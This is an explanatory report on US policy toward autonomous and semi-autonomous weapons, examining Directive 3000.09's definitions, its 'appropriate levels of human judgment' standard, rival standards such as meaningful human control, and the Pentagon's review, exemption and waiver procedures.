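# Congressional investigation of US autonomous weapons, and which of them should be prohibited

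## What autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are

An autonomous weapon can pick out a target and attack it without a person having chosen that target. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles or hunting enemy radars. Cheap sensors and better image-recognition software now make it practical to build many more, for use against a wider range of targets, such as vehicles, ships, buildings and people. These weapons appeal to militaries partly because they could keep fighting after an enemy has jammed the radio link to the operator.

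The Pentagon sets the main US rules on these weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) permits autonomous weapons as long as their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

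The policy became a public dispute in 2026. In February and March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no news of a revision had surfaced by early December. The 2023 definitions are therefore still the ones to use, though a revised version may exist.

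The Department of Defense also uses the name Department of War, a secondary title authorized by an executive order of September 2025.

### The three classes

The Department of Defense classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference.

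Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is a simple example. A crew launches it toward an area where it expects enemy radars. The drone flies around until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. The crew knows what type of target the Harpy will hit, but nobody chooses the specific radar.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. For example, a warship's gun might be switched to automatic as a dozen missiles come in. The gun's computer picks a missile, fires, and moves on to the next, faster than any sailor could. A sailor at the console can halt the firing if something goes wrong, such as a friendly aircraft straying into range. The sailor doesn't select the targets, and the gun keeps firing unless the sailor stops it.

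A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a pilot firing a "fire and forget" missile chooses a tank, launches the missile and turns for home while the missile steers itself into the tank. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, identifies and tracks them, ranks the ones the operator has chosen and times the shot, provided the operator decides which targets to attack.

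A more advanced weapon is not necessarily a more autonomous one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less on technological sophistication. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s and is arguably autonomous. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, were far more advanced. Just Security's article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes how they could adjust their course after losing radio contact, recognize and prioritize targets by camera, and detonate on impact without a command. They were still semi-autonomous, because operators picked the final targets on their screens.

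Journalists and scholars often describe the same classes in terms of a "loop". A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. Under the directive, every operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon, although the loop terms make it look like a class between the other two. A law that banned "autonomous weapon systems" and used the Pentagon's definition would therefore also ban the warship's gun, unless Congress wrote in an exception.

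Another common term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems" or LAWS, is used mostly in diplomacy, where governments have never agreed on a definition. The directive also covers weapons that apply non-lethal force, but it excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes mines, which seems a little odd at first because a mine strikes whatever triggers it, and no operator chooses the victim.

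### Where the boundary is disputed

The definitions depend on two verbs, "select" and "engage". The Department of Defense defines selecting as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The glossary does not define "engage", but it describes an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Engaging therefore means using force, such as by firing, striking or detonating.

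Except for a few exempt uses, top Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded, or issued to forces for operational use. A purely semi-autonomous weapon does not need that review, so a service or contractor in a hurry has a reason to classify its weapon as semi-autonomous.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a group of targets. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select either a single object or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. The glossary explicitly excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. Just Security is therefore too tentative when it infers from the word "particular" that very broad selections, like "any armored vehicle", probably fall outside the definition. Its complaint that the Pentagon has not specified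 how tightly bound a group must be is better founded.

In its example, aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks and attack them?

Each drone finds tanks by comparing what its camera sees with a target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or movement that its software treats as a tank. Unless something has tracked every vehicle continuously since the first sighting, the drone cannot distinguish a tank in the original formation from another of the same model that was already parked nearby. One could argue that the commander chose those tanks and the drones are only completing the attack, but each drone is in effect searching an area for a type of target, and the glossary excludes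 types. On that reading, the swarm took off as a semi-autonomous weapon and became an autonomous one on the way, with no change to its hardware or code. Just Security is slightly more cautious, suggesting that the attack would "arguably" break the chain of human judgment and asking the Pentagon to settle such cases in the text.

Some ordinary homing missiles are also hard to classify. A "lock-on-after-launch" missile flies toward its target area before its seeker switches on and selects a target. The Department of Defense still counts the missile as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics that make it as likely as possible that only operator-selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, so investigators can't determine it from the hardware alone.

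The definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its makers and users intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so many weapons could meet both definitions. Just Security discusses the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the US defense company Anduril that can recognize targets, track them and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to strike. The Altius could therefore be classed as autonomous, though it is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

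The directive deals with part of this problem. The Pentagon treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when deciding whether it needs senior review. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons again depends on intention, because it covers those with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Outsiders can't determine that intention by examining a drone. In a well-known case from the civil war in Libya, a 2021 UN report described the potential use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. STM, its manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator performs its precision strikes. The drone's specifications don't resolve the dispute, which is about how it was used on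 particular days.

Another criticism is that the definitions focus on the weapon that hits the target rather than the software that chooses it. Suppose a program sifts through sensor data and gives an officer a list of forty targets, and the officer approves each one with a tap. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a person has selected all forty, and the missiles that hit them are semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses the data, selects targets and sets the moment of attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more software under the policy, but it wouldn't do much to make the officer think carefully before each approval, which is a matter of human judgment more than of what counts as a weapon.

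### What US policy does not forbid or require

US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Nor does it require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive was reissued in 2023, pointed out that the phrase never appears in Defense Department policy. The reissued directive does not include it either.

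In practice, people can exercise "human judgment over the use of force" before a strike, when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon at all. The phrase is easily mistaken for a rule that somebody must approve every strike.

Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security says the directive is most naturally read to mean that the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The text doesn't establish this, because it sets out a procedure for senior officials to approve such a weapon but doesn't show how often they have used it.

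### Three rules from the law of war

Arguments about these weapons keep returning to three rules on how armed forces may attack.

*Distinction* means that attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

*Proportionality* applies to attacks on lawful targets that may kill civilians. Commanders must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they hope to gain. No formula exists for comparing these two unlike things, and the answer can change within minutes.

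*Precautions in attack* are the steps that attackers must take, as far as circumstances allow, to spare civilians. These steps are to check that the target is what they think it is, choose the weapon and timing that will do the least harm, give a warning where possible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

In the example of the scattered tanks, a drone that reliably recognizes tanks goes some way toward meeting the requirement of distinction. Proportionality is harder, because one of the tanks may now be beside a crowded clinic, and the commander's judgment before launch assumed an open field. The duty to call off an unlawful attack is also hard to meet if nobody is watching and the link is down. These duties fall on people, so the Department of Defense places the obligation to follow the law of war on those who authorize, direct or operate a weapon. Critics doubt that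 people can meet that obligation with a weapon that selects its own targets. The US government responds that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians.

### How Congress divides the work

Two committees in each chamber of Congress handle the military. The armed services committees, known as authorizing committees, write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets military policy and authorizes programs and spending levels. The appropriations committees, which each have a defense subcommittee, write the separate appropriations act that provides the money. A weapon program normally needs both laws, and either can restrict it.

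Congress has so far left most of this subject to the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) found that no statute governed the research, development or deployment of these weapons, so an internal Pentagon directive had become national policy by default. Later National Defense Authorization Acts added requirements to report to Congress, but the definitions and the human-judgment standard still come from the directive, which the department can rewrite without a congressional vote.

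Congress therefore has three questions to answer: what it can learn about weapons whose class may depend on tactics, software settings and intentions; which of those weapons fail the Pentagon's human-judgment standard; and which, if any, it should prohibit. The last two questions are separate because Congress might not want the country to have a weapon that meets the Pentagon's standard.

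## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The human-judgment standard is a single sentence in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09. It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and has barely changed since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which had "shall" where the new text has "will". The glossary defines 17 terms, including "operating state" and "state transition matrix", but not "judgment" or "appropriate".

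### The wording

The standard requires weapons to be "designed to allow" human judgment. This duty falls on the people who design and buy weapons, so a weapon can meet the requirement even if its crew never exercises that judgment. Other clauses require anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment.

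Under the directive, "commanders and operators" exercise the judgment, but the directive doesn't specify how to divide it between them. A commander at headquarters could therefore exercise most of it the night before, leaving little to the operator. The judgment is also over "the use of force", so commanders and operators can exercise it when deciding whether to use the weapon, without judging each target.

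"Appropriate levels" is the hardest part of the phrase to interpret. The US government explained it in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, domains such as air and sea, types of warfare, and even the functions of one weapon.

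The appropriate level of human judgment is sometimes low. The paper's examples are the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems. All three have automatic functions that can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. The government expected more such cases as the technology improved, so the appropriate level for the same job can fall over time.

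### Why judgment is not the same as control

A person can control a weapon without exercising judgment, and vice versa. Suppose an operator aims the camera, arms the warhead and presses the button for every strike, but presses it by reflex whenever the computer recommends a target. The operator has full control of the weapon but, according to the United States' 2018 paper, exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

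Suppose a pilot fires an anti-radar missile toward a stretch of desert where only the enemy has radars. The pilot can't steer the missile or call it back after firing it, but exercised judgment beforehand by considering who was in the area and what the missile would home in on.

Automation can also help people exercise judgment by taking over routine tasks, leaving them more time to understand the situation. The government cites the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as an example of software that serves human intentions by taking control away. The system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

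That example is a little too convenient because pilots practically always want to miss the ground, so the software is unlikely to act against their wishes. A commander's decision to attack depends on facts that can change after launch. The same paper acknowledges that if the two sides agree to a ceasefire between the authorization and the strike, hitting the authorized target could count as an unintended engagement. As a safeguard, the directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or get new instructions.

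### Three rival standards

People often use the Pentagon's phrase interchangeably with several others, as Just Security points out, but the rivals have different consequences.

**A human in the loop** means that a person selects the targets, as with a semi-autonomous weapon. The rule requires a person to choose but sets no standard for how carefully.

The phrase **meaningful human control** comes from the campaign to restrict autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British advocacy group, introduced it in 2013 and called for such control over individual attacks. The group later listed its elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; human judgment and a chance to intervene in time; and accountability.

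The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, asks more of the person who launches the attack. That person must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, have "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of targets", and have a quick way to call off the attack. Brazil's version at the UN talks required the ability to override the machine, but only "when operationally possible", so the requirement might not apply to a missile whose radio link the enemy has jammed. In a study of the talks, *The CCW Debate and Its Implications for VSD*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) saw little room for consensus among governments on the central terms.

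The United States rejected "control" as the central idea. It argued that control is one means of complying with the law of war and shouldn't become an end in itself, and that smart weapons often give people more control over force because users can set when, where and how they strike. Both points are reasonable, but they are mostly objections to requiring manual steering. Article 36 and ICRAC ask largely for information, time and a way to stop an attack, and a person needs at least information and time to exercise judgment.

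**Ultimate human responsibility** comes from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, who proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. Despite the name, the bill defines it as an ability, not as liability for what goes wrong. A commander or operator must be able to exercise "informed human agency" in order to do the following:

- understand the weapon's operational context, through training and through design features that help people oversee it;
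- "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the weapon's use of force, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design";
- ensure compliance with US and international law, including the rules of engagement.

The second item is weaker than it looks, because the "or" could mean that the ability to supervise the weapon is enough, without any ability to stop it. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" is also nearly circular. The requirement is supposed to constrain the design, but a manufacturer could build a weapon with no radio link and then argue that the design makes intervention inappropriate. But the bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates, so it would apply to software that recommends targets as well as to autonomous weapons.

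Senator Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defense bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft uses both his phrase and "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The directive may acquire another term, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon's update to be consistent with a policy that military AI be "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is much closer to control than to judgment.

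### Four hard cases

The table shows how each standard would probably apply to four weapons or ways of using them.

| Case | Human-judgment standard | Human in the loop | Meaningful human control | Ultimate human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defense on automatic for an hour | Permits | Forbids | Article 36: probably permits; ICRAC: forbids | Permits |
| Missile that searches for a type of ship after losing contact | Can permit | Forbids | Forbids, except perhaps on Brazil's version | Probably permits |
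| Approval of machine-made target lists too fast to check | Unclear | Permits | Forbids | Unclear |
| Drone that re-acquires a chosen target | Permits if it is very likely the same target | Permits only if it is the same target | Depends on whether someone is still watching | Probably permits |

A captain who expects a missile attack might switch the ship's guns to automatic for an hour, with a sailor supervising. The human-judgment standard easily allows this, since the government itself cites the ship defense systems Phalanx and Aegis as examples. A rule requiring a human in the loop would forbid it, because the captain can't select missiles before the enemy launches them. Kelly's Senate bill expressly exempts weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

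The guns seem to meet Article 36's elements if the captain knows how they behave and what else is flying nearby. But nobody has time to deliberate about a missile that will arrive in seconds, so ICRAC's wording, read literally, rules out this defense. One could reply that the captain deliberated before switching the guns on, but that is essentially the American argument for requiring judgment rather than control.

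Suppose a missile flying toward an enemy destroyer loses contact with its crew, continues to a patch of sea, and searches for any ship that matches the target profile of that type of destroyer. The missile is then acting as an autonomous weapon, because a type of ship isn't a specific target group. The human-judgment standard can still permit this if the missile stays within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack, because it has no way to receive new instructions.

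The United States' 2018 paper describes two ways to limit such a weapon in advance. The commander can confine it to an area that is itself a lawful target, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Or the designers can have it look for a signature that civilian objects don't normally give off, such as the frequency of a military radar. Neither works well for a missile that identifies ships by their shape in a busy shipping lane. The lane is not itself a lawful target, and a freighter might look enough like a destroyer for the seeker to mistake it for one.

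ICRAC's version of meaningful human control forbids the missile because nobody can notice a change in the situation or call off the attack. Brazil's version might allow it because intervention is no longer "operationally possible". Kelly's definition probably allows it too, because of its wording on system design.

Suppose the officer who approves a program's list of forty targets has only a few minutes to review the next list. The officer can see a photograph and a confidence score for each target but has no time to check when the photograph was taken or who else is in the building. If the program is right nine times in ten, the list contains about four mistakes, and the officer will probably approve all four.

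An in-the-loop rule permits this because a person selected every target, but it forbids the ship's gun, which shoots only at incoming missiles. Meaningful human control is a better standard for the first case, because ICRAC's version requires time to deliberate and Article 36's requires accurate information.

The human-judgment standard should forbid it too, since this officer is hardly different from the operator who presses the button by reflex. But the Pentagon would have several defenses. The standard is about design, and the software may well allow careful checks that the unit works too fast to do. A commander may have exercised judgment earlier, when approving the program's rules for picking targets. And the software may not count as a weapon, which is the gap that CSIS wants to close.

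In the directive's interface rules, the Department of Defense requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit. But no rule requires the screen to show the evidence for each target, or the unit to give the officer time to read it.

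Kelly's definition comes closer, because the officer's agency must be "informed". But it requires the officer to understand the weapon's operational context, not to know whether a particular building is a barracks. A well-trained officer with a working cancel button might satisfy the definition without checking anything.

This case matters because the military already relies on targeting software. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as intelligence and targeting software, a formal program of record. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a push to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. This doesn't show that officers there approved targets without checking them. Such software could even improve their judgment by doing the sorting and leaving them more time for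 each decision. The result depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check targets or to strike more of them, and a simple log of approvals wouldn't show which they did.

In a hypothetical case, an operator selects a truck and the drone follows it. The truck goes under some trees, and the drone loses sight of it. A minute later, a truck of the same model comes out on the other side, and the drone attacks it. Drones with part of this ability already exist. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, although operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

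The directive has no rule on re-acquiring a lost target. By analogy with its rule for lock-on-after-launch missiles, the drone is still semi-autonomous if it lost the truck only briefly on an empty road. If it lost the truck for ten minutes in heavy traffic, it is in effect choosing a new one. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon somewhere between these cases, but the directive gives no figure for how likely it must be that the truck is the same one.

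The in-the-loop rule has a similar problem, because the drone complied only if it found the right truck, and people may not know whether it did until afterward. A live video link matters more for meaningful human control, because an operator who is still watching can call off the strike if a school bus stops beside the truck.

### Is the standard too flexible?

The best argument for flexibility is that the four cases need different rules. Requiring a person to approve every shot would protect civilians in the target-list case, if the person had time to look, but would get sailors killed in the ship case. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the UN said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

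The United States added in 2018 that fixed rules would soon become obsolete. A weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with better sensors, endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives. The law of war is similarly flexible. Its proportionality rule has no formula either, and few people would abolish it for that reason.

Critics complain that nobody can fail such a standard. Human Rights Watch said that the 2023 directive missed an opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on development. Michael Horowitz, who headed the relevant Pentagon policy office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular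 weapon system", according to an earlier Breaking Defense article.

The complaint is somewhat overstated. A missile that keeps searching for targets after its time limit violates the directive, and so does a weapon whose trained operators can't tell whether it is switched on. But these rules mostly test whether a weapon does what its commander intended, not whether the commander knew enough, or limited the weapon enough, when forming that intention. Suppose a commander orders a missile to sink any destroyer of a certain type within 5,000 square miles over the next two days. If the missile does that, it passes the time and area test, however little the commander knew about the shipping in the area.

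The comparison with proportionality also has a weakness. Courts can make the meaning of vague legal terms clearer by applying them to real cases and publishing their reasons. But the Pentagon applies the human-judgment standard to its own weapons, so outsiders have few precedents to learn from. The Pentagon can also revise the standard. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update ordered in June might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk uses.

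### What an auditor would need

The Pentagon could make the standard auditable if officials recorded the appropriate level of human judgment for each weapon before fielding it, when they don't yet know which strikes will go wrong. The standard would stay flexible because the level could still differ from weapon to weapon.

The entry for the ship's gun might read roughly as follows. The captain decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and may do so only if a current radar picture shows no friendly or civilian aircraft within a stated distance. Automatic mode lasts an hour, and the gun fires only at objects approaching faster than a stated speed. A trained sailor stays at the console. If the radar picture fails or an unidentified aircraft comes near, the sailor returns the gun to manual until the captain decides again. The ship's computer records every order and every shot. An investigator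 could check each point against the record, and a captain who left the gun on automatic for a week would clearly have broken the rule.

The other cases need different entries:

- For the target list, officials would have to say whether the officer's approval is the main decision or only a last check on somebody else's. They would also have to specify what evidence the officer must see, how old it can be, and how much time the officer needs to examine it, which testers can measure.
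- For the drone, they would have to say how long a target can be out of sight before the operator must select it again.
- For the missile, they would need to know how often its target profile mistakes a merchant ship for a destroyer. They would also need a short time limit, because nobody can tell a missile without a radio link that a ceasefire has begun.

Officials would also have to set a minimum, some decision that a person must always make however good the software becomes. The government said in 2018 that no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and that better technology will make less human involvement appropriate more often. Without a minimum, the human judgment considered appropriate for any weapon could eventually shrink to the decision to switch it on.

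## How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds and destroys truck-mounted missile launchers. Soldiers launch it toward a district where they think launchers are hidden. The drone circles for up to two hours, compares each vehicle with a target profile based on a launcher's shape and heat, and dives into the first match. It has no radio link, because the Army expects the enemy to jam one. The drone is an autonomous weapon that fits none of the exemptions in Directive 3000.09, so it must go through the full approval process.

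### The first approval

The Army can do a lot of work on the drone before any top official has to approve it. The first senior review comes before "formal development". For the largest programs, that stage starts at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it starts after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology. By then the Army could have built and flown several prototypes, and might be reluctant to abandon them.

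Three officials must then approve the drone: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Any one of them can block it. The Department of Defense requires them to verify seven things:

- The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, given how the Army plans to use the drone.
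- The drone finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or gets new instructions.
- The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.
- Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep failures rare and limit the damage they do.
- The Army has plans to test the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action.
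- The Army has plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

For this drone, nearly all the human judgment happens before launch, so the Army's case would depend on what the soldiers will know about the district, such as how old the reconnaissance is and how many ordinary trucks are on the roads. The directive does not specify how much they must know, so the three officials have to decide.

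The limits on time and area are also harder to meet than they look. The drone can't ask for new instructions, so it has to end the mission by itself, perhaps by disarming its warhead and landing in a field. A clock is enough to enforce the time limit, but the drone must know its location to stay within the area limit, and an enemy who jams radio links will probably jam satellite navigation too.

### Legal review and testing

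The Army must also have lawyers review whether the drone is consistent with US and international law, especially the law of war. They would ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the drone at launchers in particular or whether it is liable to hit trucks of all kinds. They review the weapon and its intended use, so they can't determine in advance whether a particular strike will be proportionate.

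Engineers next check that the hardware and software meet the specification, and then testers find out how the drone performs in realistic conditions. It has to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers playing the enemy should be free to hide launchers under nets, put heaters inside plywood dummies and park real launchers among delivery trucks. If the drone attacks the dummies, they should be allowed to try the trick again after the engineers have fixed the drone. The testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the drone does that nobody designed it to do.

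In testing, a realistic setting matters as much as realistic enemy tricks. Suppose the drone mistakes one ordinary truck in 500 for a launcher. On a test range with 20 trucks, it has about a 96% chance of making no mistakes. In a district with 1,000 trucks and two launchers, a group of these drones that checked every vehicle would mistake about two trucks for launchers. A drone that performed almost perfectly on the range could therefore be about as likely to hit a delivery truck as a launcher.

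The directive doesn't set an error rate that would determine whether this drone passes. The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is sensible, since no weapon is free of error. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them.

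The Army does most of this testing itself. The main independent check is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans for the largest programs and others designated for oversight. If DOT&E doesn't oversee the drone, the Army must still test it, but nobody independent has to approve the plan.

### The second approval and later changes

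The Army needs approval again before fielding the drone. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman take part in both reviews, but in the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

The second review mostly covers results, rather than mostly plans like the first. The officials verify that the Army has demonstrated that the drone, its displays and its training allow appropriate human judgment. They check that lawyers have completed the full legal review and that the Army has a system for noticing changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that might cause failures. They also check that programmers can change the software quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

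Quick reprogramming makes the drone safer, but it also means the approved version may soon be replaced. After the initial operational tests, the Army must test further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Suppose an update lets the drone land on a roof, switch off its engine and wait for a launcher to pass. That is a new operating state, and DOT&E can order extra tests of how the drone behaves in it. Changes to how the drone moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

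The senior officials must repeat both reviews if the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Adding fuel trucks to the target list would probably require new reviews. Retraining the image-recognition software on pictures of snow-covered launchers might not, although it could change the error rate just as much.

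### Who decides whether a weapon needs review

The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the senior officials. The group has representatives from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, DOT&E and four parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military, so the group has no outside experts.

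The group also advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, described it as "essentially a clearing house" for people developing weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the group and a new full-page flow chart turned a vague process into a procedure officials could follow.

But the group gives this advice only "when requested". Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that it was unclear who determines whether a weapon needs review. In practice the service that wants the weapon seems to make the first decision, because it has to submit any weapon "for which approval is required". A service that decides its weapon is exempt doesn't have to ask anyone else. It should still record that decision before development and again before fielding.

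### What avoids senior review

Four classes of weapon are exempt from senior review, but they must still pass a legal review and testing and meet the human-judgment standard. The directive doesn't explain the exemptions, but most of the reasons are easy to guess.

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. An operator has already chosen the target.
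- Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base or vehicle with people in it against an attack that leaves little time to react or involves too many incoming weapons at once. People may die if the defense is slow.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, robotic vehicles or uncrewed ships are also exempt.
- Autonomous weapons are exempt if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link would be an example.

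The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A base's automatic gun doesn't need senior review to shoot down incoming rockets, but it does if it also picks out and shoots people running toward the fence.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. These vehicles have no crew to protect, and the wording doesn't limit the exemption to sudden or overwhelming attacks. A supervised weapon on a robotic ship might therefore be exempt even if it attacked an approaching patrol boat with ten sailors aboard, since the boat is arguably equipment.

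Systems entirely outside the directive, such as cyber tools, mines and unarmed vehicles, don't need its tests or legal reviews either. According to DefenseScoop (2023), Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. An unarmed scout drone is outside the directive even if it finds the targets that an armed drone then attacks.

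### How a label can decide

Suppose the Army adds a radio link to the launcher-hunting drone and gives a soldier a tablet. When the drone finds a match, it sends a picture to the soldier, who taps "attack" or "ignore". The drone has the same camera, target profile and warhead, but the Army can now call it semi-autonomous and skip both senior reviews.

Requiring a soldier to tap before the weapon attacks lets the soldier recognize a delivery truck and spare it. But the programmers could leave the old software in place and just switch off the mode that attacks without a tap. On the Pentagon's flow chart, the Army could then answer yes to whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

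If a war then started and the enemy jammed the radio link, the drones would be useless unless somebody turned the autonomous mode back on. The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Officials would therefore have to decide the question they avoided earlier, with thousands of drones already in the field and soldiers under attack. The Army might also not have tested the autonomous mode thoroughly, because it never intended to use it.

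Requiring senior review for any weapon that could choose and attack its own targets after a software change alone would remove most of this problem. But this rule might cover a great many guided weapons, and three busy officials can't examine them all. A narrower rule could cover only weapons with a complete autonomous mode already installed, whether or not anyone intends to use it.

### The waiver

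The Army could also seek a waiver in this emergency. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterward.

The waiver covers only the senior reviews. The separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, so the service still can't field an untested weapon. In practice, though, officials outside the service use the senior reviews to check that it has done the tests properly. If the need is urgent enough to skip that check, the service will probably hurry the tests too.

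There is a good case for some kind of waiver. If an enemy is sinking ships with a new type of drone boat and an untried autonomous defense might stop it, people could die during a month of meetings. But a waiver that expired after 90 days would also deal with such an emergency, and it would force officials to review the weapon once the immediate danger had passed.

### What is known about past reviews

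Very little information about senior reviews is public. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, the Pentagon said the policy had not yet "required" any weapon to go through senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* contrasts that answer with the Pentagon's later silence.

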